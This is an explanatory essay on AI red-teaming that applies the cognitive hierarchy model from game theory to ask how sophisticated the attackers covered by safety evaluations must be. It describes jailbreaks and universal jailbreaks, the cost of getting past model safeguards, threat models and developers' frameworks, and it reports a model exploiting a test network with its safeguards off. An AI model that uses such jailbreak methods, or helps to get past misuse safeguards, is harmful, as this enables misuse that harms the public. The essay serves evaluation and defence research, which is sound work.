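# How much attacker sophistication must an AI red team cover? The cognitive hierarchy model applied to safety evaluations

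## What a red-team result says, and about which attackers

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system on behalf of its developer or a regulator, to find its weaknesses before a hostile user does. The attackers are called a red team, and developers now also train models to do part of the work. The method comes from computer security, where red teams imitate the intruders a company has reason to fear. Its main use in AI is to judge how well a system withstands misuse, meaning deliberate use to cause harm, and developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model. Each result comes from attackers with particular skills, money and time. Real attackers vary much more, and some may be more sophisticated than anyone on the red team. Developers, government institutes and researchers disagree about how much of that range a red team has to cover.

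### Safeguards and jailbreaks

The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes an AI model, which is the trained network, from an AI system, which is the model together with its user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. A red team can attack either, and the results can differ because the model alone may comply with a request that a safety filter would have blocked.

The filters are one kind of safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. System safeguards do this for people who already have access, access safeguards keep attackers off the system altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the protections effective as attacks change. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards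 Against Misuse*, imagine a developer that uses them all at once. It trains the model to refuse, screens questions and answers with separate classifiers, checks identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of holes and updates its models every 24 hours. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting.)

A jailbreak is a way past these protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, uses the word for adversarial prompts that circumvent a model's refusal training and elicit harmful help. Many jailbreaks are narrow and work only for particular questions or circumstances. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain; Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, likens it to a recipe. The difference matters because the harms that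 worry evaluators most take many exchanges with the model, and an attacker with only narrow jailbreaks has to keep finding new ones. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition of a universal jailbreak, which requires that the method be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out and that the answers match what unrestricted access would have given.

### Safeguard evaluations and capability evaluations

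A safeguard evaluation tests how well a model's protections resist someone trying to misuse it. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues set out, threat experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to some large harm. Red-team members then try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any input they like, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Banning testers' accounts would slow their search, so the developer instead adds to their recorded time whenever a real user would have lost an account. Each tester's results form a curve relating time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer extrapolates from all the curves to a single trend, which measures the effort misuse takes rather than giving a pass or fail.

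*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. The effort required can also change quickly between releases. The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

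A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with its safeguards off or reduced. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes several methods. Evaluators may compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe enough, or test it for a skill that experts say attackers need but lack. They may also have novices work through a simulated part of an attack, some with the model and some without it. The difference between the groups' results is the model's uplift, the amount it adds to what people could already do by other means.

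The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measures capability. The institute built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and tested whether the models could find and exploit an attack path unaided. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The institute adds that these results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment. They are strong evidence of what the model can do, but they don't show whether a member of the public could get it to do so. The FAR.AI figures measure what it takes to get past safeguards but not how much damage an attacker could then do, so an estimate of harm needs both kinds of evidence.

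### What goes into a threat model

Either kind of test assumes an attacker, and a threat model states explicitly who that attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, starts with the attacker's aim: the malicious task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how harm would follow. The aim determines which requests belong in the test.

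The rows below describe the attacker's means. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) grades attackers on several attributes. The first four rows give the ends of Zhang's scales, and the row on access follows the American guideline.

| Attacker's means | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | No relevant knowledge of the field | Intuitive mastery, highly innovative |
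| Skill with AI models | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |
| Access to the system | Limited use through the developer's interface | The model's code and parameters |

Zhang adds the attacker's organisation, from a lone individual to an institution of a hundred people or more, and the laboratories or computing facilities the attacker already has. The grades come from literature on terrorism, biosecurity and computer security, and nobody has yet shown that they predict who succeeds in misusing a model. They are still useful for seeing what a phrase like "a skilled attacker" leaves out. For example, a small extremist cell may be patient and expert in its field but have little money or equipment.

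Developers vary widely in how they describe attackers. Zhang reviewed the attacker descriptions in twelve developers' published safety policies, as they stood in April 2026, for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse. The start-up Magic describes a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft uses grades such as "low-skilled actor". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in any of these domains. Zhang argues that nobody can reliably interpret a red-team result without a stated attacker, and the effect of small choices in test design supports this. For example, an evaluator who counts a task as done if one attempt in a hundred works assumes a more patient and better-funded attacker than one who allows five attempts.

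In AI red-teaming, "coverage" usually refers to the range of harms a system might produce, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming. A team can achieve this kind of coverage by trying every category of harmful request with the same modest skill. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that computer security red teams, by contrast, model the goals, resources and methods of specific attackers. It criticizes AI red teams for often speculating about threats without grounding them in intelligence about real ones.

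### Finding a break and failing to find one

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. To show that no attacker can get through, a red team would have to test every attacker, or have some reason to think that the ones it tested represent the rest. If a red team finds no successful attack, that is therefore evidence about the attackers who took part, and applying it to anyone else requires further argument.

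If every attempt of a certain kind independently has the same chance *q* of success, and 100 attempts all fail, then *q* is below about 3% with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to an attacker with a better method, whose *q* the 100 failures did not measure. Even with the same method, an attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to succeed. If *q* is 1%, a defence withstands 100 attempts about 37% of the time and 500 attempts less than 1% of the time. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests accounts for this by counting the model as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. The test covers the main model without the classifiers that surround it in production, so it measures only one layer of the defence.

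Anthropic, for example, acknowledges this limit in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued when a reported jailbreak led the government to restrict its Fable 5 model. The company says that thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak, but that someone will probably find one eventually. These claims are consistent because the red-teaming is evidence of how hard a universal jailbreak is to find for testers like those who took part, while the forecast covers everyone who will try later.

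In testimony to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, quoted by Zhang, the machine learning professor David Krueger said that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This is right about safety against all attackers but too strong for narrower claims. Clymer and colleagues argue only that their imaginary developer's model is safe from novices, whom they define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Their argument requires red-team members who are on average more competent than such novices, competitively resourced and well motivated. If these people cannot get through in a given time, weaker attackers presumably cannot either. The inference runs from stronger attackers to weaker ones, and it also requires a separate case that only novices matter for the harm in question.

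Even the downward inference has to be checked against the dollar figures. FAR.AI's finding for the two strongest models covers spending only up to $14,000, less than half of the $30,000 that the definition allows a novice. A safety case of that kind that cited the leaderboard would still have to account for a novice who spends more than $14,000.

It is harder to draw conclusions about attackers more sophisticated than the red team. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that an organisation may be unable to match a malicious actor's resources, time or niche expertise, and that a faithful imitation could itself be dangerous or unethical. It advises developers to compare the red team with the relevant attacker and make up for any shortfall, for instance by giving testers more access or splitting a complex task into parts. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety between measured and actual risk,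 without saying how wide. In the related field of laboratory security, where the concern is theft of the model itself, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that companies can buy red-teaming against persistent criminal groups and some leading state institutions. No general standard exists for testing against the most capable attackers, and the agenda warns that weaker exercises may create a false sense of security.

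Capability evaluations have the same asymmetry. If a model completes a dangerous task, it is capable of it, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators were poor at elicitation, which is getting a model to show the most it can do. In a passage about Claude Opus 4.6 that Zhang quotes, Anthropic conceded that it might soon be hard or even impossible to show clearly that a model hasn't reached the next level of dangerous capability.

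Successful attacks also need careful interpretation. A narrow jailbreak proves only a narrow weakness. When a developer has given the red team inside knowledge to make up for its small size, a successful attack shows that the vulnerability exists, but not whether an outsider would have found it.

### The question in symbols

Suppose that attackers can be sorted into levels, 0, 1, 2 and so on, by how many steps of strategic reasoning they do. The idea comes from the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong, in which each player of a game responds to a mix of players who reason fewer steps. Write *p*(*k*) for the share of attackers at level *k*, and *h*(*k*) for the harm to expect from one of them with the safeguards in place. The average harm per attacker is then

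*p*(0)*h*(0) + … + *p*(*K*)*h*(*K*) + [ *p*(*K*+1)*h*(*K*+1) + *p*(*K*+2)*h*(*K*+2) + … ]

where *K* is the covered level, the most sophisticated type that the red team has reproduced. The tests supply estimates of *h*(0) up to *h*(*K*). Everything in the square brackets belongs to the tail, the attackers above *K*, and nobody has measured the harm they could do. A developer who releases the model has made a decision about them anyway. The central question is whether the shares *p*(*k*), together with the measured harms, can put a ceiling on the part in brackets, or on the harm from a single attacker above *K*.

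People who have to make such decisions give four answers about what a red team should do. Some would cover the common attackers, arguing that most real attempts come from the lower levels and few from the highest. Others would test with the strongest attacker available. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, does this by giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker "might put in much more effort". A third group would measure how much money or time a break takes and ask how many attackers would spend that much. A fourth would assume that breaks will happen and judge the developer by how soon it notices a working attack and shuts it down.

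## The cognitive hierarchy model and its use for attackers

To estimate the shares *p*(*k*), an evaluator needs a theory of how far people think ahead about their opponents. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, built one from laboratory games. Game theorists usually predict a Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given what the others actually do (the best response). That requires players to predict each other correctly, and people who are new to a game often fail to. The cognitive hierarchy model still assumes that players act sensibly on their beliefs, but allows those beliefs to be wrong.

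### The model step by step

Level-0 players do no strategic reasoning, and in the standard version they pick each action with equal probability. A level-1 player believes everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response to random play. A level-2 player believes the others are a mix of levels 0 and 1 and chooses the best response to that mix. In general, a level-*k* player believes the others are at levels 0 to *k*−1.

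Write *f*(*h*) for the true share of players at level *h*, and *gₖ*(*h*) for the share that a level-*k* player believes to be there. Then

*gₖ*(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [ *f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k*−1) ] when *h* is below *k*, and

*gₖ*(*h*) = 0 when *h* is *k* or higher.

Players therefore judge the relative numbers of shallower players correctly, but they ignore opponents who think as far as they do or further. Camerer and colleagues give a psychological reason for each omission. Working memory limits how many steps a person can follow, and people don't always recognise their own limits, so it does not occur to them that others might reason more deeply. People also tend to overrate their skill relative to others, which is why the model leaves out equally deep thinkers as well as deeper ones. A variant in which players recognise others at their own level fitted five data sets less well.

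The shares come from a Poisson distribution:

*f*(*k*) = e^(−*τ*) *τ*^*k* / *k*!

The only parameter, *τ* (tau), is the average number of reasoning steps in the population. The argument for a Poisson distribution is that a level-*k* player has to do all the calculations of the lower levels and then combine them, so a larger share of people should drop out at each further step. If the ratio of *f*(*k*) to *f*(*k*−1) is proportional to 1/*k*, the distribution is Poisson. It is also convenient, and in four of the five data sets that Camerer and colleagues checked, it fitted almost as well as a version that estimated the share at each level separately.

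### Guessing two thirds of the average

The standard example is a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Even if everyone else picked 100, a player should not go above 67. If nobody goes above 67, nobody should go above about 45. Repeating this reasoning leads to the equilibrium, where everyone picks 0. In experiments, the average is typically between 20 and 35.

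The table works out the model's predictions for *τ* = 1.5, ignoring the small effect of a player's own number on the average.

| Level | Share of players | Average this player expects | Number chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | No expectation | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.5% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 35.9 | 23.9 |

A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and chooses two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player knows that levels 0 and 1 occur in the ratio 22.3 to 33.5 and ignores all other levels, so they treat the others as 40% level 0 and 60% level 1. They expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and choose two thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player treats the others as 27.6% level 0, 41.4% level 1 and 31.0% level 2, expects an average of 35.9, and chooses 23.9.

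The average choice across the whole population is about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3. Still higher levels settle close to that number. A player who reasoned all the way to 0 would lose to a level-3 player, because the best choice depends on how far the others actually reason.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Camerer and colleagues estimated *τ* for 24 data sets from guessing games, choosing the value that best reproduced the average number picked. Their introduction gives the median as 1.61, but the 24 values they list have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, and range from 0 to 4.9. Much of the variation is between kinds of people, as these results from the paper show.

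| Players | Number of players | Average choice | Estimated *τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| American high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economists with doctorates | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

They then tried the model on other kinds of game, including 33 games in which two players choose from short lists of actions, 22 games whose equilibrium requires players to randomise, and a game about entering a market with limited room. Across 60 separate estimates, the median *τ* was 1.55, and the middle half lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The model fitted better than Nash equilibrium in every data set. They conclude that *τ* values between 1 and 2 explain the results of nearly 100 games, and suggest 1.5 as a general-purpose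 guess.

The model also clearly fails in three of twelve games designed by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson. Players in those three games often chose the equilibrium action, although no number of reasoning steps leads to it. The model's best fit there was with *τ* set to 0, which treats every player as choosing at random.

### Rival models and a lower estimate

The closest alternative is the level-*k* model, in which each player believes that all the others are exactly one level below. In the guessing game, players at levels 0 to 3 choose 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8, and the choices approach 0 at higher levels. A level-3 player assumes that nobody is at level 0 or 1, so beliefs become less accurate as the level rises, whereas in the cognitive hierarchy model they become more accurate.

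Quantal response models start from the observation that people make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. If *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a*, the player chooses *a* with a probability proportional to e^(*λu*(*a*)), where *λ* (lambda) measures the player's precision. If one of two actions has an expected payoff one unit higher, a player with *λ* = 0 chooses it half the time, a player with *λ* = 1 about 73% of the time, and a player with *λ* = 3 about 95% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players err in this way and allow for each other's errors. Stahl and Wilson combined such errors with levels of reasoning in what is now called the quantal level-*k* model.

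Under exact best response, an attacker who has worked out the best target never tries another, so a defender can leave the second-best target unprotected. But a quantal attacker tries every target with some probability.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared these models on 142 two-player games from ten earlier studies, with 13,863 recorded choices. To guard against overfitting, they fitted each model to nine tenths of the games, scored its predictions for the remaining tenth, and repeated this with different divisions. The quantal level-*k* model predicted best on the pooled data. The cognitive hierarchy and level-*k* models did about equally well on most of the data sets, which suggests that their different assumptions about beliefs matter little in short games. Nash equilibrium did worse than every behavioural model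 on eight of the ten data sets. Wright and Leyton-Brown then built a two-parameter model that combines quantal errors with cognitive hierarchy beliefs, and it outperformed all the published models.

Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate of *τ* is much lower than 1.5. On the pooled data, they put more than 99% probability on a value between 0.70 and 0.76, although their introduction gives 0.51 to 0.59. One possible reason for the low estimate is that in the plain cognitive hierarchy model only level-0 players act unexpectedly, so mistakes by higher-level players look like level-0 play and lower *τ*. But the quantal level-*k* model allows for mistakes separately, and it still placed about 32% of players at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Wright and Leyton-Brown take this as a sign that non-strategic play really is common. They also considered whether small games hide deep reasoning,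 since 108 of the 142 games offered each player only three actions. In the four games with more than five actions, the median estimate was even lower, at 0.22, but four games is a small sample.

The disagreement over *τ* makes a large difference to anyone who wants to apply the model to attackers. The share of players above level 3 is less than 1% at *τ* = 0.73, about 7% at 1.5, and about half at the game theorists' 3.7.

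Most of this evidence comes from games that people play once. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied 394 students who each played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In a single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. At the start of each game, the students chose one of ten strategies for the whole game, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated how common each strategy was among the other players.

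The stated beliefs were essential because students with different beliefs can choose the same strategy. A student who always defects may be a level-1 player who thinks the others choose strategies at random, a level-2 player who thinks the others are all at level 1, or someone whose beliefs do not fit the model. Using both strategies and stated beliefs, Gill and Rosokha could classify a substantial fraction of the students as level 1 or level 2. Students who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2, and students in general moved towards level 2 with experience.

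Both results should make evaluators cautious. A developer's records of attempted misuse show what attackers did, but seldom what they believed about the safeguards, so the records alone may not reveal any attacker's level. A distribution estimated from newcomers will also be out of date once they have practised.

### The evaluator as a level-*k* player

The model also shows how an evaluator could mistakenly ignore attackers at its own level or higher. If the evaluator is the level-*k* player and the attackers are the other players, the belief *gₖ* is the threat model, and the best response is the choice of tests and safeguards. At level 1, the evaluator would prepare only for people who type harmful requests without thinking about safeguards. At level 2, it would also prepare for people who have thought one step about how to get round them. In general, an evaluator at level *k* has a covered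 level *K* of *k*−1 and gives zero weight to every attacker above it.

Setting the share *p*(*k*) to zero for every level above *K* removes those levels from the estimate of harm, however large *h*(*k*) would be. More testing at the covered levels makes *h*(0) to *h*(*K*) more precise but does not correct this omission. It may even increase the evaluator's confidence, because a level-*k* player is right about the relative numbers of weaker attackers. With *τ* = 1.5, an evaluator at level 3 would expect levels 0, 1 and 2 to make up 28%, 41% and 31% of attackers, and would observe those proportions among attackers at these levels. The evaluator could not tell from these observations that the threat model was missing 19% of all attackers.

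Unlike level-*k* players, real evaluators recognize that attackers may outdo a red team, and both Anthropic and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warn of this. But a developer who acknowledges stronger attackers and still bases the release decision only on the harms measured at the covered levels makes the same decision as a level-*k* player who has never thought of them.

An evaluator need not copy this error. Camerer and colleagues describe how people behave in experiments, without recommending it, and an analyst outside the game can use the whole distribution *f*(*k*), including the levels that each player overlooks. Camerer and colleagues calculated how much more a person could have earned than the subjects did by best-responding to the model's forecast. Depending on the data set, this was between 17% and 71% of the gain available to someone who knew exactly how everyone would play. Best-responding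 to the Nash equilibrium forecast would have captured between −4% and 39%. So the model is useful for predicting a population as a whole, provided that the analyst knows *τ* and what each level does. It offers possible values for the shares *p*(*k*), but not for the harms *h*(*k*).

### How security researchers have used the model

Security researchers have already applied the model to attackers, and in each case they had to decide what a level means.

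*On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Sanjab and Saad, 2016) models an electricity grid with six transmission lines. An attacker tries to make the grid's protection system disconnect one line by mistake, and the operator can protect one line. A level-0 attacker picks a line at random, a level-1 attacker picks the line carrying the most power, and a level-2 attacker can calculate which disconnection would cost the most. All three assume that the operator defends at random. The levels therefore measure knowledge of the grid, and the level-1 and level-2 attackers would both be at most level 1 in the original sense of the term. Sanjab and Saad chose the types themselves and tried different mixtures of them. They also use *τ* differently, for how common each level is relative to the one below, so *τ* = 0.5 means half as common.

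Sanjab and Saad compared a defence fitted to the mixture with the equilibrium defence, in which the operator randomises. Because the attacker gains exactly what the operator loses, the equilibrium defence is also the worst-case defence, which minimises the greatest harm any attacker could do. They report that the fitted defence improves the operator's expected result by 78% at *τ* = 0.5, 67% at *τ* = 1 and 55% at *τ* = 5, and conclude that the advantage shrinks as skilled attackers become more common. But the payoffs printed in their paper imply gains of about 14%, 13% and 48%. The gain is largest where skilled attackers are most common because the most skilled attacker in their model always attacks the same line and never considers that the operator might expect it.

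The same payoffs also show how much a defender can lose by underestimating an attacker. When low levels predominate, the fitted defence is to protect the line with the most power, which holds the expected loss to about $38,800 against a level-1 attacker. Against a better-informed level-2 attacker, the loss rises to about $142,300. The worst-case defence would hold the loss to about $110,200 against either attacker, so the fitted defence saves a great deal if the threat model is right but loses 29% more if a level-2 attacker arrives.

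*Green Security Game with Community Engagement* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2020) models patrols against poachers, where rangers change their patrols in response to tips from local informants. A level-0 poacher knows nothing of the tips and reacts to the routine patrol, with quantal errors. The tips change how often rangers visit each site, a level-1 poacher notices the change and reacts to it, and so on up. In this model, a level is a round of adaptation to the rangers' observed behaviour. The highest type, level ∞, has adapted so fully that its behaviour and the patrols it causes are consistent with each other.

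The researchers again stipulated the levels, and their evidence comes from simulations of randomly generated games. Rangers who planned the best possible patrols for level-0 poachers made the same error as the evaluator. Their patrols did worse, on average, when the poachers were in fact fully adaptive, and planning for adaptive poachers recovered part of the loss.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Cloud Security* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2025) studies a game in which people play the defender. It places the defender, a human security analyst, at level 1 and the attacker, a program that learns from its own rewards without modelling the defender, at level 0. In each of 40 rounds, the defender protects one of six points in a simulated network and the attacker strikes one. The 80 participants were online workers employed in software and IT. Half saw only their payoffs and results, while the other half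 also saw forecasts based on the model of the attacker. The paper reports that the forecasts led to better protection of data.

Their later paper, *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), does not support this. It reports the same numbers of participants and the same session times as the earlier one, so it appears to analyse the same experiment. Participants with forecasts protected on average 0.859 of the data by value, and those without them protected 0.853, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.33). A small benefit remains possible, because the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects. The scoring also left little room for effects that large, since an attacker could compromise at most one point per round.

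The 2026 paper also states that its results do not test the theory, because the levels were an assumption about which side is more sophisticated. The participants' observed behavior was simpler than a best response. They tended to defend the same point again after a success and to move elsewhere after a failure. The assumption about the attacker is doubtful too, now that GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into the AI Security Institute's hardened test network in every run. A defender who assumes that an automated attacker is at level 0 rules out by definition a sophisticated one, which should cause the most concern.

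None of these researchers measured how real attackers are distributed over levels. Sanjab and Saad suggest that a grid operator could learn the distribution from historical data, but did not attempt it. Depending on the study, a level also represents knowledge of a system, adaptation to a patrol, or a role in a game. An estimate of *τ* from the guessing game does not obviously apply to any of these.

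### Differences between laboratory players and attackers

Players in the laboratory choose from a list of actions that everyone can see. The model needs this list because level-0 players choose from it at random, and every higher level builds on level 0. A chatbot user can type anything, and almost all random strings are meaningless, so a literal level-0 attacker would be harmless and defending against one would provide no protection. An evaluator has to define level 0 in some other way, for instance as a plain harmful request, and every higher level depends on that definition.

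An open-ended list also leaves room for methods nobody has thought of. The cognitive hierarchy model derives each level's action from the levels below, so it cannot account for an attack that comes from elsewhere, such as a discovery about how the AI model processes text. A similar problem appeared on a small scale in the laboratory, in the three Stahl and Wilson games, where players regularly chose an action that the model's steps never reach.

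The experiments also mostly measured play without feedback, whereas an attacker can see one method fail and try another. Practice changes behaviour. When the same group plays the guessing game repeatedly, the average moves close to 0, and the students in the prisoner's dilemma study moved up a level. Attackers of a deployed system also have less need to predict the defence, because the developer has to choose the safeguards first and attackers can then probe them, much as the poachers in Huang and colleagues' model watch the patrols. An attacker who reasons only one step ahead but can observe the defence may do better than one who reasons several steps ahead but has to guess at it.

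Finally, the stakes in the laboratory are small, and the players are mostly students who were not selected for their determination. When Camerer and colleagues compared games played for $1 and for $4 per person in each period, the estimate of *τ* was about twice as high at the larger stake. It was also high, at 3.0, among people who had chosen to enter a newspaper guessing contest. People who set out to misuse an AI system have also chosen to do so, and some of them badly want to succeed, which would suggest a *τ* well above 1.5 among serious attackers. But casual users who try a forbidden question once may well resemble the players in Wright and Leyton-Brown's data, with an average below 1. An evaluator could defend almost any value from 0.7 to nearly 4, depending on which group they assume attackers resemble.

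## The case for covering the attackers who are common

A red team has limited time, and it can't spend the hours it uses to imitate a state weapons laboratory on attacks that thousands of people could try. Developers already make such trade-offs. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive capability assessments from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

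Evaluators who would spend the time on common attackers further argue that most misuse comes from people of modest skill, so protecting against them stops the most attacks. They also say that the few actors with great skill and money already have resources such as their own experts and laboratories, so an AI model adds less to what they can do.

### Adding up harm over types of attacker

Suppose that *N* people a year try to misuse a model, and that *p*(*k*) is again the share of them at level *k*. Let *s*(*k*) be the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards and carries out the harm, and *d*(*k*) the damage if they succeed. The expected harm for the year is

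*N* × [ *p*(0)*s*(0)*d*(0) + *p*(1)*s*(1)*d*(1) + *p*(2)*s*(2)*d*(2) + … ]

The product *s*(*k*)*d*(*k*) is the harm per attacker, earlier written *h*(*k*). The claim that most attackers have modest skill concerns *p*(*k*). The claim about other means concerns *d*(*k*), which should count only the damage an attacker could not have done without the model. A state programme that can already make nerve agents may be extremely dangerous and still have a low *d*(*k*).

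Testing reduces harm when it reveals a weakness that the developer then fixes, because the fix lowers *s*(*k*) for every attacker who would have used that weakness. Almost any attacker can use a weakness that a novice can find, whereas few can use one that takes an expert to find. Experts may switch to another weakness once the simple one is fixed, but the fix still stops the novices.

### How many attackers are above the covered level

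With 10,000 attackers a year and *τ* = 1.5, a red team that covers levels 0 to 3 misses about 656 attackers. If it covers levels 4 and 5 as well, it misses about 45. Fewer than one attacker a year is above level 8. The table lists the number of attackers missed for other values of *τ*.

| *τ* | Above level 3 | Above level 5 | Above level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 66 | 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1.5 | 656 | 45 | Fewer than 1 |
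| 2.5 | 2,424 | 420 | 11 |
| 3.7 | 5,058 | 1,699 | 137 |

These counts show how dangerous the missed attackers would have to be to change the priorities. At *τ* = 1.5, the 656 attackers above level 3 cause as much total harm as the other 9,344 only if they do about 14 times as much harm per attacker. The 45 above level 5 would have to do about 220 times as much per attacker to match everyone else. At *τ* = 2.5, the ratios are only about 3 and 23.

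Whether ratios like these are realistic depends on how quickly harm rises with sophistication. If an attacker at each level does *r* times the harm of one at the level below, then level *k*'s share of the harm is proportional to (*τr*)^*k* / *k*!, so harm follows a Poisson distribution across levels with mean *τr*. At *τ* = 1.5, levels 0 to 3 account for 93% of the harm if all attackers do equal harm, 65% if harm doubles with each level, and 34% if it triples. At *τ* = 2.5, their share is 27% if harm doubles. The case for covering common attackers is therefore good where harm rises slowly with skill, as it may for fraud or harassment, and much weaker where only skilled attackers can cause a disaster. All these figures also depend on the Poisson distribution holding at levels so rare that nobody has observed them.

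### Which attackers the developers' frameworks cover

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for the model abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Many of these thresholds also specify a type of attacker, usually someone with little skill.

For known chemical and biological weapons, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, covers individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it covers well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers also guard against teams backed by leading states and against their own insiders, up to the chief executive. Sophisticated attackers therefore come into scope as models become able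 to help them, which fits the claim about *d*(*k*). But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. For novel weapons, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use.

Anthropic made its clearest argument from attacker numbers in May 2025, when it narrowed its standard for preventing model theft. An earlier version of the policy had required Anthropic to check that its models were highly protected against theft by "non-state attackers". Anthropic then excluded sophisticated insiders and state-controlled insiders from the attackers this standard covered. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible. Relatively few employees could steal a model,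 so in its view they did not significantly affect the risk. The argument has a gap, because one thief can pass a stolen model to any number of people. Far fewer people may be able to carry out a theft or jailbreak than can use the result.

For biology and chemistry, OpenAI also starts with novices. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company commits to evaluating how likely severe harm is in actual deployment, with its safeguards in place. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the "High" threshold for these fields. A model reaches it by meaningfully helping "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats.

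OpenAI's High threshold for cyber attacks depends on how much of an attack a model can automate, not on the attacker's skill, as SC Media reported. The next threshold, "Critical", works similarly. OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at this level in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model like this supplies much of the skill, so a novice who gets past its safeguards may do as much damage as an expert once could. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so these definitions may soon change.

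Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026), evaluators first identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then the minimum abilities a model would need for each. When a model reaches that threshold, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by considering, among other things, how well the safeguards work, what rival models already offer, and "the historical incidence and severity of related events". Frequency and severity are two of the terms in the sum over attackers, although Google does not publish a calculation. Version 3.1 also added a lower tier of thresholds for significant risks that may appear before the severe ones, with proportionate mitigations.

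The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) says that its members' cyber thresholds typically depend on whether a model could significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or could complete an attack without human intervention. Amazon, for example, specifies a moderately skilled actor with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. But Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" and does not specify an attacker.

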